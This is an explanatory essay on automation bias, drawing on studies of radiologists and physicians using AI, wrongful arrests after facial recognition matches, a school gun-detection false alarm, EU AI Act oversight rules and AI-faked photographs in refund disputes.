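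RSNA reports that in an earlier eye-tracking study, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were more accurate with AI and spent longer looking at regions that contained real lesions. The two results are compatible because marks on an image draw attention to the places they mark, which helps when the marks are in the right place but leaves less attention for the rest of the image.

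In practice, the helpful marks seem to outweigh the missing ones. Sánchez summarises the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it.

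The Swedish trial's gain of 1.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women doesn't show that its radiologists resisted automation bias, because that net figure could include a loss from cancers they missed by following the AI. About 8 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer found at screening or in the interval that followed. Suppose the AI failed to mark one in five of those cancers (an invented figure), or 1.6 per 1,000 women. If readers' sensitivity for the unmarked cancers fell from 71% to 39%, as it did in the English experiment, they would miss about 0.5 more cancers per 1,000 women. A net gain can conceal such a loss with any AI that often helps and seldom misleads.

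### Experience as protection

Experts also resisted false findings better in studies of other images. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans. When the AI flagged a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so the unchanged figure for the most experienced readers is weak evidence that they are immune.

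The English screening readers, who were also experienced, dismissed false marks but missed cancers that had no mark. Experience may help more with commission errors because a mark gives an expert something to examine and reject. When the software marks nothing, the expert has to keep searching the whole image with no sign of where to look. Similarly, warning the students in the flight simulator about omission errors did not help them.

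### Wrong answers accepted and right answers refused

Doctors can also rely on the machine too little, which Parasuraman and Riley call disuse. A doctor who always ignored the machine would never follow a wrong reading, but patients would lose the benefit of its correct ones. If a measure of overtrust leaves out disuse, anything that makes doctors more suspicious of the machine will look like an improvement.

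Yan, Fang and colleagues measured both in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026). They gave 315 medical cases with images to three AI models. The first was OpenAI's o3, working as an agent that showed its steps and could search the literature, analyse images and use clinical calculators. The second was o3 without these tools. The third was an older model, GPT-4o, which answered without showing any reasoning. Three physicians, who did not know which model gave which answer, ranked the final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted a first place as trust and anything lower as distrust.

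| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that physicians trusted | 23.9% (49) | 27.4% (67) |
| Correct answers that physicians distrusted | 4.6% (5) | 52.9% (37) |

The tools made little difference to how often physicians trusted a wrong answer, and with these numbers, a gap of 3.5 percentage points could easily be chance. The tools made a large difference to how often physicians accepted correct answers. They almost always accepted them from the agent but rejected about half of them from the same model without tools. Yan and colleagues' statistical test combined the two kinds of error, trusting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, and 32 of the 50 errors avoided with the agent were rejections of correct answers.

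The ranking method probably produced much of this difference, because only the answer ranked first in each case counted as trusted. If both versions of o3 were right, one still had to count as distrusted, and the physicians usually ranked the agent first. If all three models were wrong, one still had to count as trusted. Physicians who ranked at random would have "trusted" a third of wrong answers and "distrusted" two-thirds of correct ones. The study also had only three physicians, and they made no decisions about patients.

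The study shows why the two rates should be considered together. The agent was right in only 34.9% of cases, so even with a moderate rate of misplaced trust, 49 of the 154 answers that physicians ranked first were wrong. Models in late 2026 are far more capable than o3, so rejecting a correct answer is increasingly often the worse mistake.

A randomised trial that Sánchez reviews supports the same conclusion. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access would have done much better if they had adopted all its answers. The researchers suggest that these physicians may have prompted it poorly or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

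### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy is to make people commit to an answer before the machine shows its own. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and Buçinca and colleagues published an influential test of it in 2021. Someone who already has an answer will notice when the machine disagrees and has a reason to look again. Someone who sees the advice first tends to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study that adapts such remedies for AI models, lists deciding first among the measures that reduce over-reliance in people. Pesapane calls it "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring and recommends it to trainees.

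Making a diagnosis before seeing an AI's advice does not fully protect people from its errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants diagnosed X-rays, then saw the AI's decision and heatmap and could change their answers. Right advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong advice lowered it by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 among students. No group saw the advice from the start, so the study can't show how much harm deciding first prevents.

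A doctor may also make a correct first judgement but still act on the machine's wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists graded breast images and chose what to do next while seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. When the estimate was wrong, trainees who still graded the image correctly changed their plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. A wrong grade with the right plan occurred in only 4.3%. A clinic that asks doctors for a first judgement should therefore ask for both the grade and the plan.

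A reader who must finish a full examination before opening the AI's output can't use that output to save time or effort, so a hospital that bought the software to reduce its workload would lose part of that benefit. Deciding first should help most with cancers that the software misses, because a reader who has already marked a suspicious spot has a finding to defend when the AI shows none.

### Explanations and heatmaps

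Explanations might let people check a machine's answer without redoing all its work, but the results have been mixed. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

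Explanations can make people rely more on a machine partly because the software usually produces one for its wrong answers too. Sánchez writes that most explanations of this kind are approximations computed after the prediction. They can change when the image changes slightly, and two methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A heatmap that looks equally convincing over right and wrong answers has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it looks like evidence but provides almost none, like the photograph of macadamia nuts beside a claim about their evolutionary family. Pesapane warns trainees that a heatmap shows where the software found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. The supposed AI in the 2023 mammography experiment had a heatmap, which evidently did not keep readers from following its wrong answers.

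According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A box around a suspicious spot on a mammogram is fairly easy to check, since the reader can examine the spot in seconds. This may be why the English readers dismissed so many false marks. A BI-RADS category alone is no easier to check than doing the task, because the reader has to read the whole mammogram. A fluent paragraph supporting a diagnosis may be no better if following the argument takes as much medical reasoning as reaching the diagnosis.

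The visible steps of an AI agent fall somewhere in between. Physicians preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 84% of cases, most often because it cited medical literature or guidelines. Doctors can look up these citations. In one published example, a guideline led the model to reject a heart drug that was dangerous for a patient with asthma. But a citation reassures people even if they don't look it up. When physicians distrusted the agent's reasoning, a common fault was misapplying a relevant source. A reader who checked only that the source existed would miss this error.

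Even a good explanation covers only what the software detected, so a box can help a reader reject a false finding but can't point to a cancer the software missed. Adding more boxes doesn't solve this and may slow readers down. The English readers took a median of 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none, though the images with many marks may have been harder to read anyway.

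### Warnings about AI error

Vicente and Matute ran three experiments with an invented disease to test a warning, which is easy to add and is meant to make people monitor the machine more closely. Participants, who needed no medical training, looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided which colour was more common. Depending on the instructions, a majority of dark cells meant that the patient was either ill or healthy. An AI gave its recommendation above each of 60 pictures. It was wrong on 10 of them, the ones with one particular 60-to-40 mix. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI.

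In the first experiment, researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and told others that 80% were correct. The next two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

| Experiment and group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same mix after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
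| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, a warning roughly halved the errors that people made by following the AI. In the third, the same general warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. In the last row, people who worked alone almost never got these pictures wrong, so nearly all the errors in the other two groups came from the AI's advice. The task required only a look at the picture, and most people in those two groups had noticed that the AI made mistakes. On average, those who had noticed put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%.

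The last column shows that people who had worked with the faulty AI went on making its characteristic error after it was gone. In the third experiment, the unwarned group still made reliably more errors than the group that had never had the AI, and the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude from this that a warning reduces the inherited bias. But showing that would require a reliable difference between the warned and unwarned groups, and there was none. The second experiment supports their conclusion better.

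Warnings did not make people reject the AI's correct advice in these experiments, but people could do the task perfectly well without advice and lost nothing by doubting it. With real mammograms, a reader who becomes warier may also dismiss correct marks, just as general warnings about deepfakes made viewers doubt a real confession.

More thorough preparation does not remove the problem. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. After the 2023 mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing the software's confidence level, teaching users how it reaches its results and making them feel accountable. Accountability did little, however,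 to help the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested.

### Laboratory tasks and real decisions

In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) review recent research on how people use AI advice. They conclude that getting users to engage with advice has drawbacks, and they criticise the research for largely failing to reproduce realistic decisions. That criticism applies to much of the evidence on remedies for overtrust, which comes from students, people recruited online and physicians who rank answers to exam questions.

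It is hard to say which way the unrealistic tasks bias the results. Doctors with a real patient have more reason to be careful, and they can order another scan or ask a colleague. But software in experiments is wrong much more often than software in clinics, which gives participants more chances to catch its errors. A radiologist whose software has been right for months has less reason to check it than someone who has just seen it fail ten times in an hour. Experiments with many planted errors may therefore overstate how often AI misleads doctors, but understate how readily a doctor would follow any single error.

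Laboratory sessions are also too short to show whether people lose the skill they need to notice the machine's errors. Sánchez found one study of this, by Budzyń and colleagues, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The patients or the season may have differed, so this is only an early sign of lost skill. If the decline is real, it would weaken the remedy of having doctors decide before they see the machine's reading, which depends on their own judgement being good.

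Individual doctors also can't easily tell when their software has become less reliable, because they see one patient at a time and often learn of a missed cancer years later, if at all. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that an update to the AI or the mammography machine could change the AI's performance without even experienced readers realising. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients. These tests give doctors a current error rate to help them judge how far to trust the AI, without relying on anyone to stay suspicious through a day of normal mammograms.

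## Arrests based on a machine's reading of an image

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), an investigation of American police departments, reports that facial recognition software performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs. No independent test has measured how accurate it is when police use it, with surveillance images and an officer who picks one face from a list of candidates. A hospital, by contrast, can test its software on images whose correct reading it knows.

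In a facial recognition search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown person, the probe image. The software turns the face into a string of numbers, compares it with the numbers for every face in a database of mugshots or driving-licence photographs, and lists the most similar faces with a similarity score for each. It can produce such a list even when the person is not in the database.

### A match 300 miles away

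Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused, he asked again, and she called her mother. Police later arrested Robert Dillon. The fullest account of the police response is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed in court on Dillon's behalf.

The next morning an officer used his phone to take two pictures of the suspect. Dillon's lawyers believe the officer was photographing a computer screen showing the restaurant's surveillance video, which would have added glare and lost detail. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the suspect was a regular customer.

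O'Connell sent images to nearby police agencies. On 15 December, Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that he had run them through a facial recognition program. O'Connell's notes record "a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon", a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. By Dillon's account, he told O'Connell that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was convinced.

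In January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, and she wrote that she was "100%" sure about Dillon's. Two days later, a search O'Connell had requested found no sign of Dillon's two vehicles on the county's licence-plate readers on the day of the incident or the days either side. The case file has no entries for the next six months. At the end of July O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant. His application described the match and the lineup but, according to the complaint, left out the plate search, the phone call, the distance to Fort Myers and the manager's remark about a regular customer.

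A judge signed the warrant on 1 August, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife on 26 August. He spent the night in custody and pledged the title to his truck to raise his bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October. Dillon sued in June 2026, and the amended complaint names the city, both officers and the Jacksonville sheriff.

The arrest is beyond dispute, since News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026) includes video of it. The 93% figure is also well documented, because the complaint quotes it from O'Connell's notes and from the warrant. Other parts of the story are still allegations, including that the screen was photographed, that Walters passed on the figure without any caution, and that O'Connell left out evidence knowingly or recklessly. The complaint introduces many of these with "upon information and belief",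 a phrase lawyers use for what they infer but cannot yet prove.

Police deny that they relied on the software alone. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) reports that two witnesses picked Dillon's photograph, while the complaint describes only one and says nobody showed the girl any photographs. The plate search is limited evidence of innocence, because plate readers miss many journeys and people travel in other people's cars. The distance is much stronger evidence, because a man from Fort Myers is unlikely to be a regular at a restaurant 300 miles away.

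If the complaint is accurate, this was the strong form of automation bias, since O'Connell knew of the contrary evidence. He may have felt that he was trusting his own eyes, because he had compared the mugshot with the video and thought he saw the same man in both. But the software had picked that mugshot out of millions because it looked like the man in the video.

### How many innocent people look alike

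Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. A search of 10 million faces would then return about 100 innocent people. If the culprit is also in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about 101 matches, and each has about a 1% chance of being him. If there is only an even chance that he is in the database, the figure drops to about 0.5%. Florida's system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At the same error rate, a search of all of them would return about 385 false matches, although some would be different pictures of the same person.

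The match is still strong evidence, because such a low false-match rate gives it a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. But the starting odds for one face among 10 million are about 1 to 10 million, and the match raises them only to 1 to 100. If other evidence had already given police a suspect at even odds, the same match would raise the odds to 100,000 to 1. A match therefore leaves far more doubt when police use it to find a suspect than when they use it to check one.

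Real programs rank their candidates, and the culprit is likely to rank near the top if the picture is sharp. The first person listed therefore has a more than 1% chance of being the culprit. The ranking is much less reliable when the picture is dim and the face is half-turned. The "93%" doesn't fix this, because a similarity score measures how close two strings of numbers are, not the probability that two pictures show the same person. Several people could score 93% against the same probe image. The complaint alleges that Walters did not tell O'Connell how many candidates the search had returned or how the others had scored.

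A simple check can rule out most of the lookalikes. If one person in twenty in the database lives near enough to the restaurant to be a regular, asking where each of the 100 lookalikes lived would have left only about five and eliminated the rest, including Dillon.

### Why the witness adds so little

In a photo lineup, police show a witness the suspect's picture among "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent. An innocent suspect found through a tip or a fingerprint has no special reason to look like the culprit, so a witness who picks him provides new information. But a face search turns up a suspect because he looks like the culprit. Police choose the fillers to resemble the suspect, so they will usually look less like the culprit than he does. Gary Wells, an Iowa State University psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told the Post that police may effectively "trick"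 the witness this way. "Of course they're going to pick him", he said.

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the lineup. If she picks an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, her choice has a likelihood ratio of 6. If she picks an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, the ratio is only 1.2.

| Evidence after a search of 10 million faces | Likelihood ratio of the added evidence | Odds that the person is the culprit |
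|---|---|---|
| The match alone | – | 1 to 100 |
| The match, then a witness who picks the lookalike | 1.2 | 1 to 83 |
| The match, then a witness as reliable as in an ordinary lineup | 6 | 1 to 17 |
| The match, then a fingerprint from the scene | 10,000 (illustrative) | 100 to 1 |

Even if the lookalike problem did not affect a witness, the witness's identification would still leave the odds well against guilt. The warrant for Dillon treated the lineup as separate confirmation, stating that the manager had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters". The manager had seen the customer several times, which should have made her a better witness than most, but she made her choice more than two months after the incident. Her certainty shows only how closely Dillon resembled the customer.

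Police who are confident in a match may also steer the witness toward that suspect. After an assault on a security guard at a station near St. Louis, detective Matthew Shute ran a blurry image of a hooded, partly masked man through facial recognition, and the candidates included Christopher Gatlin. The guard had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. Shown six photographs, he discarded Gatlin's and pointed to another man. The detectives did not immediately accept this choice. When the guard brought Gatlin's picture back and said he wasn't sure, one of them urged him to imagine the two men in stocking caps. The guard then chose Gatlin, and the detective said "Okay!" and had him sign the photograph.

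That statement was the only evidence when police filed their complaint against Gatlin. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge threw out the identification after watching the body-camera video, and prosecutors dropped the case. Shute testified that he did not think this was a reliable way to identify a suspect.

Specialists make similar mistakes. After watches were stolen from a shop, a trained examiner for the state of Michigan picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates, and later described under oath how well his lips, cheeks and facial hair matched the thief's. Detroit police arrested Williams, who was innocent. A 2012 study cited by the Post found that fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when the computer had placed a print near the top of its list. The examiners were looking closely at the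 prints, so the ranking must have affected how they judged what they saw or how carefully they checked prints lower on the list.

### Eight arrests, or fifteen

The Post identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Seventeen of those gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23, 15 had at least once arrested someone without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own rules. Some of the people arrested may have been guilty. In Florence, Kentucky, one of four people arrested this way pleaded guilty.

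The Post also found eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a match. Basic checks would probably have cleared most of them:

- In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.
- Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested, had full sleeves of tattoos that the suspect lacked, according to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU.
- Porcha Woodruff, also arrested in Detroit, was eight months pregnant, and the suspect was not.
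- Miami police did not look at Jason Vernau's bank records or at the time of his transaction.

Other sources give higher totals. Yu and Wessler named 14 people in spring 2026, and the ACLU's complaint for Dillon gives 15. The totals differ partly because the ACLU counts false matches and so leaves out Vernau, whom the software identified correctly. He had cashed a genuine $1,500 cheque on the day someone else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000, and a bank investigator sent police the wrong clip.

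Most of the remaining difference between the counts comes from the delay before arrests become public. Seven people on the ACLU's list of 14 do not appear to be among the Post's eight, and police had arrested four of them before the Post published. The fifteenth case is apparently that of Jalil Richardson, who spent nearly three months in jail after the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested him. His arrest became public in June 2026. More cases have followed. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another innocent man whom Jacksonville officers arrested. All these totals are minimums, because police seldom disclose that they used the software, and only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure when the Post investigated.

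Police may not be told that a suspect's name came from face recognition software, as happened in the case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. A bank investigator looking into fraudulent withdrawals in Maryland emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought they looked alike, but those who didn't know about the face search couldn't allow for the chance that it had returned a lookalike. Williams spent six months in jail, although she had never been to Maryland.

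### Software or police work

Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames lax policing more than the technology, and there is a good case for this. Vernau's arrest shows that police can jail an innocent man based on a correct match. Federal investigators who used facial recognition after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 also collected phone locations and social media posts, and obtained more than 1,200 convictions. Police agencies accept that a match is only a lead. T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff whom Dillon is suing, said that if anyone offered a match as probable cause, the evidence that American law requires for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. The sheriff's office that runs FACES said that the system's results are "never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong.

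However, the software supplied the wrong person in every case on the ACLU's list. Federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men, and seven of the eight wrongly arrested people in the Post's report were Black. Nobody can calculate how often searches lead to a wrongful arrest, because nobody knows how many searches police run or how many false arrests stay hidden.

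Departments also share the blame with individual officers. Under Jacksonville Beach's written policy, results were "strictly investigative leads" and officers were to act on "the agency's own identity determination". The policy did not explain what such a determination required, so an officer could put the match in a lineup and believe he had complied. Better software would return fewer lookalikes, but it can't find a culprit who is missing from the database, so police would still need a rule about what counts as other evidence. Detroit and Indiana now have rules that forbid an arrest based only on a match followed by a photo lineup.

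A federal judge in Kentucky wrote in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in that case a Florence detective had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the fraud case when Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge refused the detective immunity at this stage, but the ruling only allows the suit to continue, and the detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling also leaves open whether a witness who picks a lookalike counts as corroboration.

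### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

In these arrests, people checked the machine's result badly or not at all. At Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, staff correctly rejected the machine's result within two minutes, but police still pointed guns at a teenager.

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, a system that searches images from about 7,000 cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was outside the school with friends after football practice. He had been eating Doritos, and the system flagged the bag as a gun. The Banner reports that Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image first, judged that it showed a gun and forwarded it to the school system. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the rest of the timeline.

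| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a member of the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police handcuffed Allen, searched him and found the crisp packet. Body-camera video in WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* shows several officers looking at the picture afterwards and agreeing that it looked more like a bag. They had just searched Allen and found no gun, which must have made the bag easier to see. Omnilert's spokesman said that even people who know the truth would mostly see a gun. The company has not released the image, so outsiders can't judge whether he is right.

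The second human check worked, but the principal called for police eleven minutes later. The school system first said that she had not known about the cancellation and had followed protocol, then clarified that principals should deal with the central security office directly. Its later statement adds that administrators receive cancellations as well as alerts, "for awareness purposes", but does not establish whether she received or saw this one. Calling the police was reasonable for someone who believed that a person with a gun was outside the school.

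People also seem to have worded the message with more certainty as they passed it on, as happened in Kimberlee Williams's case. Software had flagged an object for review, but the officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. If they had received the picture and the cancellation with the call, they could have approached the students very differently.

False alarms are inevitable on this scale. If each of 7,000 cameras produced one every ten years, the school system would still get 700 a year, or about two a day. Students very rarely bring guns to school, so most alerts would be false, and their consequences depend almost entirely on how staff handle them. In Charles County, also in Maryland, alerts go only to the security team, which can send a principal a picture and ask who the student is. The county's security director told The Banner that it had had no false positives.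 This procedure avoids the communication gap that occurred at Kenwood, but a principal would learn of a real gun later.

The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for humans to check. That is a fair description of the software, but the whole system includes the people who receive its alerts. In November 2026 students sued the school system, the county and Omnilert, among others. They claim that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The school system's own account describes a review procedure, so the dispute may be about whether a procedure that the principal could bypass by accident was adequate. Allen is Black, and his family and others suspected racial bias, but the state's Inspector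 General for Education rejected that explanation (WMAR-2 News, *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias. A company could try to meet the modest goal of awareness with training and warnings, though warnings had mixed results when Vicente and Matute tested them.

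The article adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face from surveillance footage. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. How much this helps depends on what the two people check. According to the ACLU's complaint, professional face examiners were wrong about 30% of the time on average in simulated searches. If two examiners' errors were independent, both would be wrong about 9% of the time. But two people looking at the same good lookalike will tend to make the same mistake, much as Skitka's pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. It would help more if one person compared the faces and the other checked where the suspect had been on the day of the crime.

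The two-person rule also has a large exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. It does not apply to them where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so a government could exempt its police. The rule does not cover a gun detector like the one at Kenwood, because the system detects objects and does not identify people. Article 26 forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on an after-the-fact face search. Dillon's warrant might have satisfied Article 26 because it also cited a lineup.

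These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that July in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

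## Fake photographs in refund claims and in court

The wrongful arrests and the false gun alert began with genuine pictures that a machine or a person misread, but in a refund dispute the picture itself may be fake, and the sender has chosen it because it looks convincing. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues interviewed 29 people who handle such disputes. Seventeen had worked for merchants and 13 for shopping platforms such as Pinduoduo and Taobao, including one who had worked for both.

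Many of the disputes involve "refund-only" claims, in which customers get their money back and keep the goods. Platforms allow these because returning a cheap or perishable item often costs more than the item is worth. The customer's photograph may then be the only evidence. Participants described synthetic or altered pictures of mould on durians, cracks along the edge of a shoe and a plastic phone case snapped in two. One merchant found that somebody had used the same altered photograph to claim refunds from four shops at once.

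### How staff judge the pictures

Merchants rely heavily on knowing their products. The seller of the phone case doubted the claim because plastic cases don't snap neatly across the middle. A clothing seller rejected a claim that a zip had fallen off, because the zip was completely embedded in the garment. Other staff zoom in on edges, check the metadata for the camera and time, search for earlier copies of the picture or ask colleagues. One platform worker said three people confer before deciding an expensive case. Some use general AI tools to check whether pictures are AI-generated, though one merchant said the results always feel unconvincing.

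Of these checks, product knowledge will probably stay useful the longest as image generators improve. A better generator removes odd edges, but a forger who doesn't know how a zip is attached may still ask it for the wrong kind of damage. Asking for more pictures is less durable. A platform worker said dishonest customers usually can't fabricate extra photographs and videos, but some generators can now keep an object consistent across pictures.

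Merchants also become suspicious when customers refuse to cooperate, for example by saying they have already thrown the item away. But honest customers throw away mouldy fruit too, and one merchant acknowledged that most customers decline to film themselves opening a parcel. If honest customers refuse about as often as dishonest ones, a refusal is very weak evidence of fraud, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

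The interviews can't show how accurate these judgements are. The researchers did not establish which pictures were fake, so some of the participants' suspicions may have been wrong. Participants could also describe only the fakes they had noticed.

### Why merchants pay anyway

Merchants often lose money even when they recognize a fake. Some platforms automatically issue a refund after receiving two pictures, sometimes before the merchant and customer have exchanged more than a few messages. According to one platform worker, refund-only appeals for 20 yuan or less almost always succeed. Another said that reviewers approve a claim by default if they can't find a problem with it. Once the platform has paid and closed the case, it is very hard for merchants to recover the money, even if they discover the fraud when they inspect returned goods.

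A merchant who appeals needs evidence about the condition of the goods. Clothing sellers may have a video from before shipping, but a fruit seller can't show what happened to the fruit on the way. One fruit seller makes about one yuan per order, far less than the labour cost of reporting a customer. Another merchant said a bad review costs more than selling several garments brings in. Merchants also can't be blunt with customers, because platforms' systems penalise negative language. Platform staff have response-time targets and no reward for stopping fraud.

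Zhang and colleagues count automation bias among the obstacles, but in many of these cases software paid the refund before anyone looked, so nobody was following an automated aid. The merchants aren't overtrusting the pictures either, since they act on pictures they don't believe, which is reliance without trust in Lee and See's terms. The number of refunds therefore doesn't measure how much people trust photographs.

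A platform may save money by refunding claims without checking them. If a check costs 5 yuan in staff time, 30% of claims are false, and staff catch half of the false ones, then checking a 20-yuan claim costs 5 yuan and saves an average of 3. But this calculation leaves out the extra fraud the policy attracts once people learn that nobody checks. It also leaves out that merchants bear much of the loss from a policy the platform sets.

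### Real and synthetic evidence in a controlled test

In *Can You Trust What You See*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested people and AI models on pictures of known origin. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food, receipts and parcels on doorsteps. An AI model described each photograph, and six image generators each made an image from the description, for a total of 1,200 synthetic images.

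The researchers recruited 136 adults online without requiring forensic training. Each judged 20 pictures, half of them real, and could answer "real", "synthetic" or "unsure". Four vision-language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) classified all 1,400 images. Excluding the 5% of "unsure" answers, people were right 64.8% of the time.

| Source of the image | Flagged as synthetic by people | Flagged as synthetic by the models (average) |
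|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 35.8% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |

People flagged 48.5% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 35.8% of real photographs, so they could tell the two apart slightly. Tan and colleagues describe people's results on the two hardest generators as no better than a coin flip because they are close to 50%, but someone flipping a coin would also have flagged about half of the real photographs.

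People were most suspicious of receipts, rejecting 51.3% of the real ones. In their written reasons, they often cited creases, warped paper or uneven text, which are normal on a real receipt. They were too trusting of pictures of damaged electronics and missed 43.1% of the fakes. Looking longer didn't seem to help. The fastest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds and were 72.0% correct, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were 60.6% correct. The slow answers were probably for harder pictures, so this doesn't mean that people should hurry.

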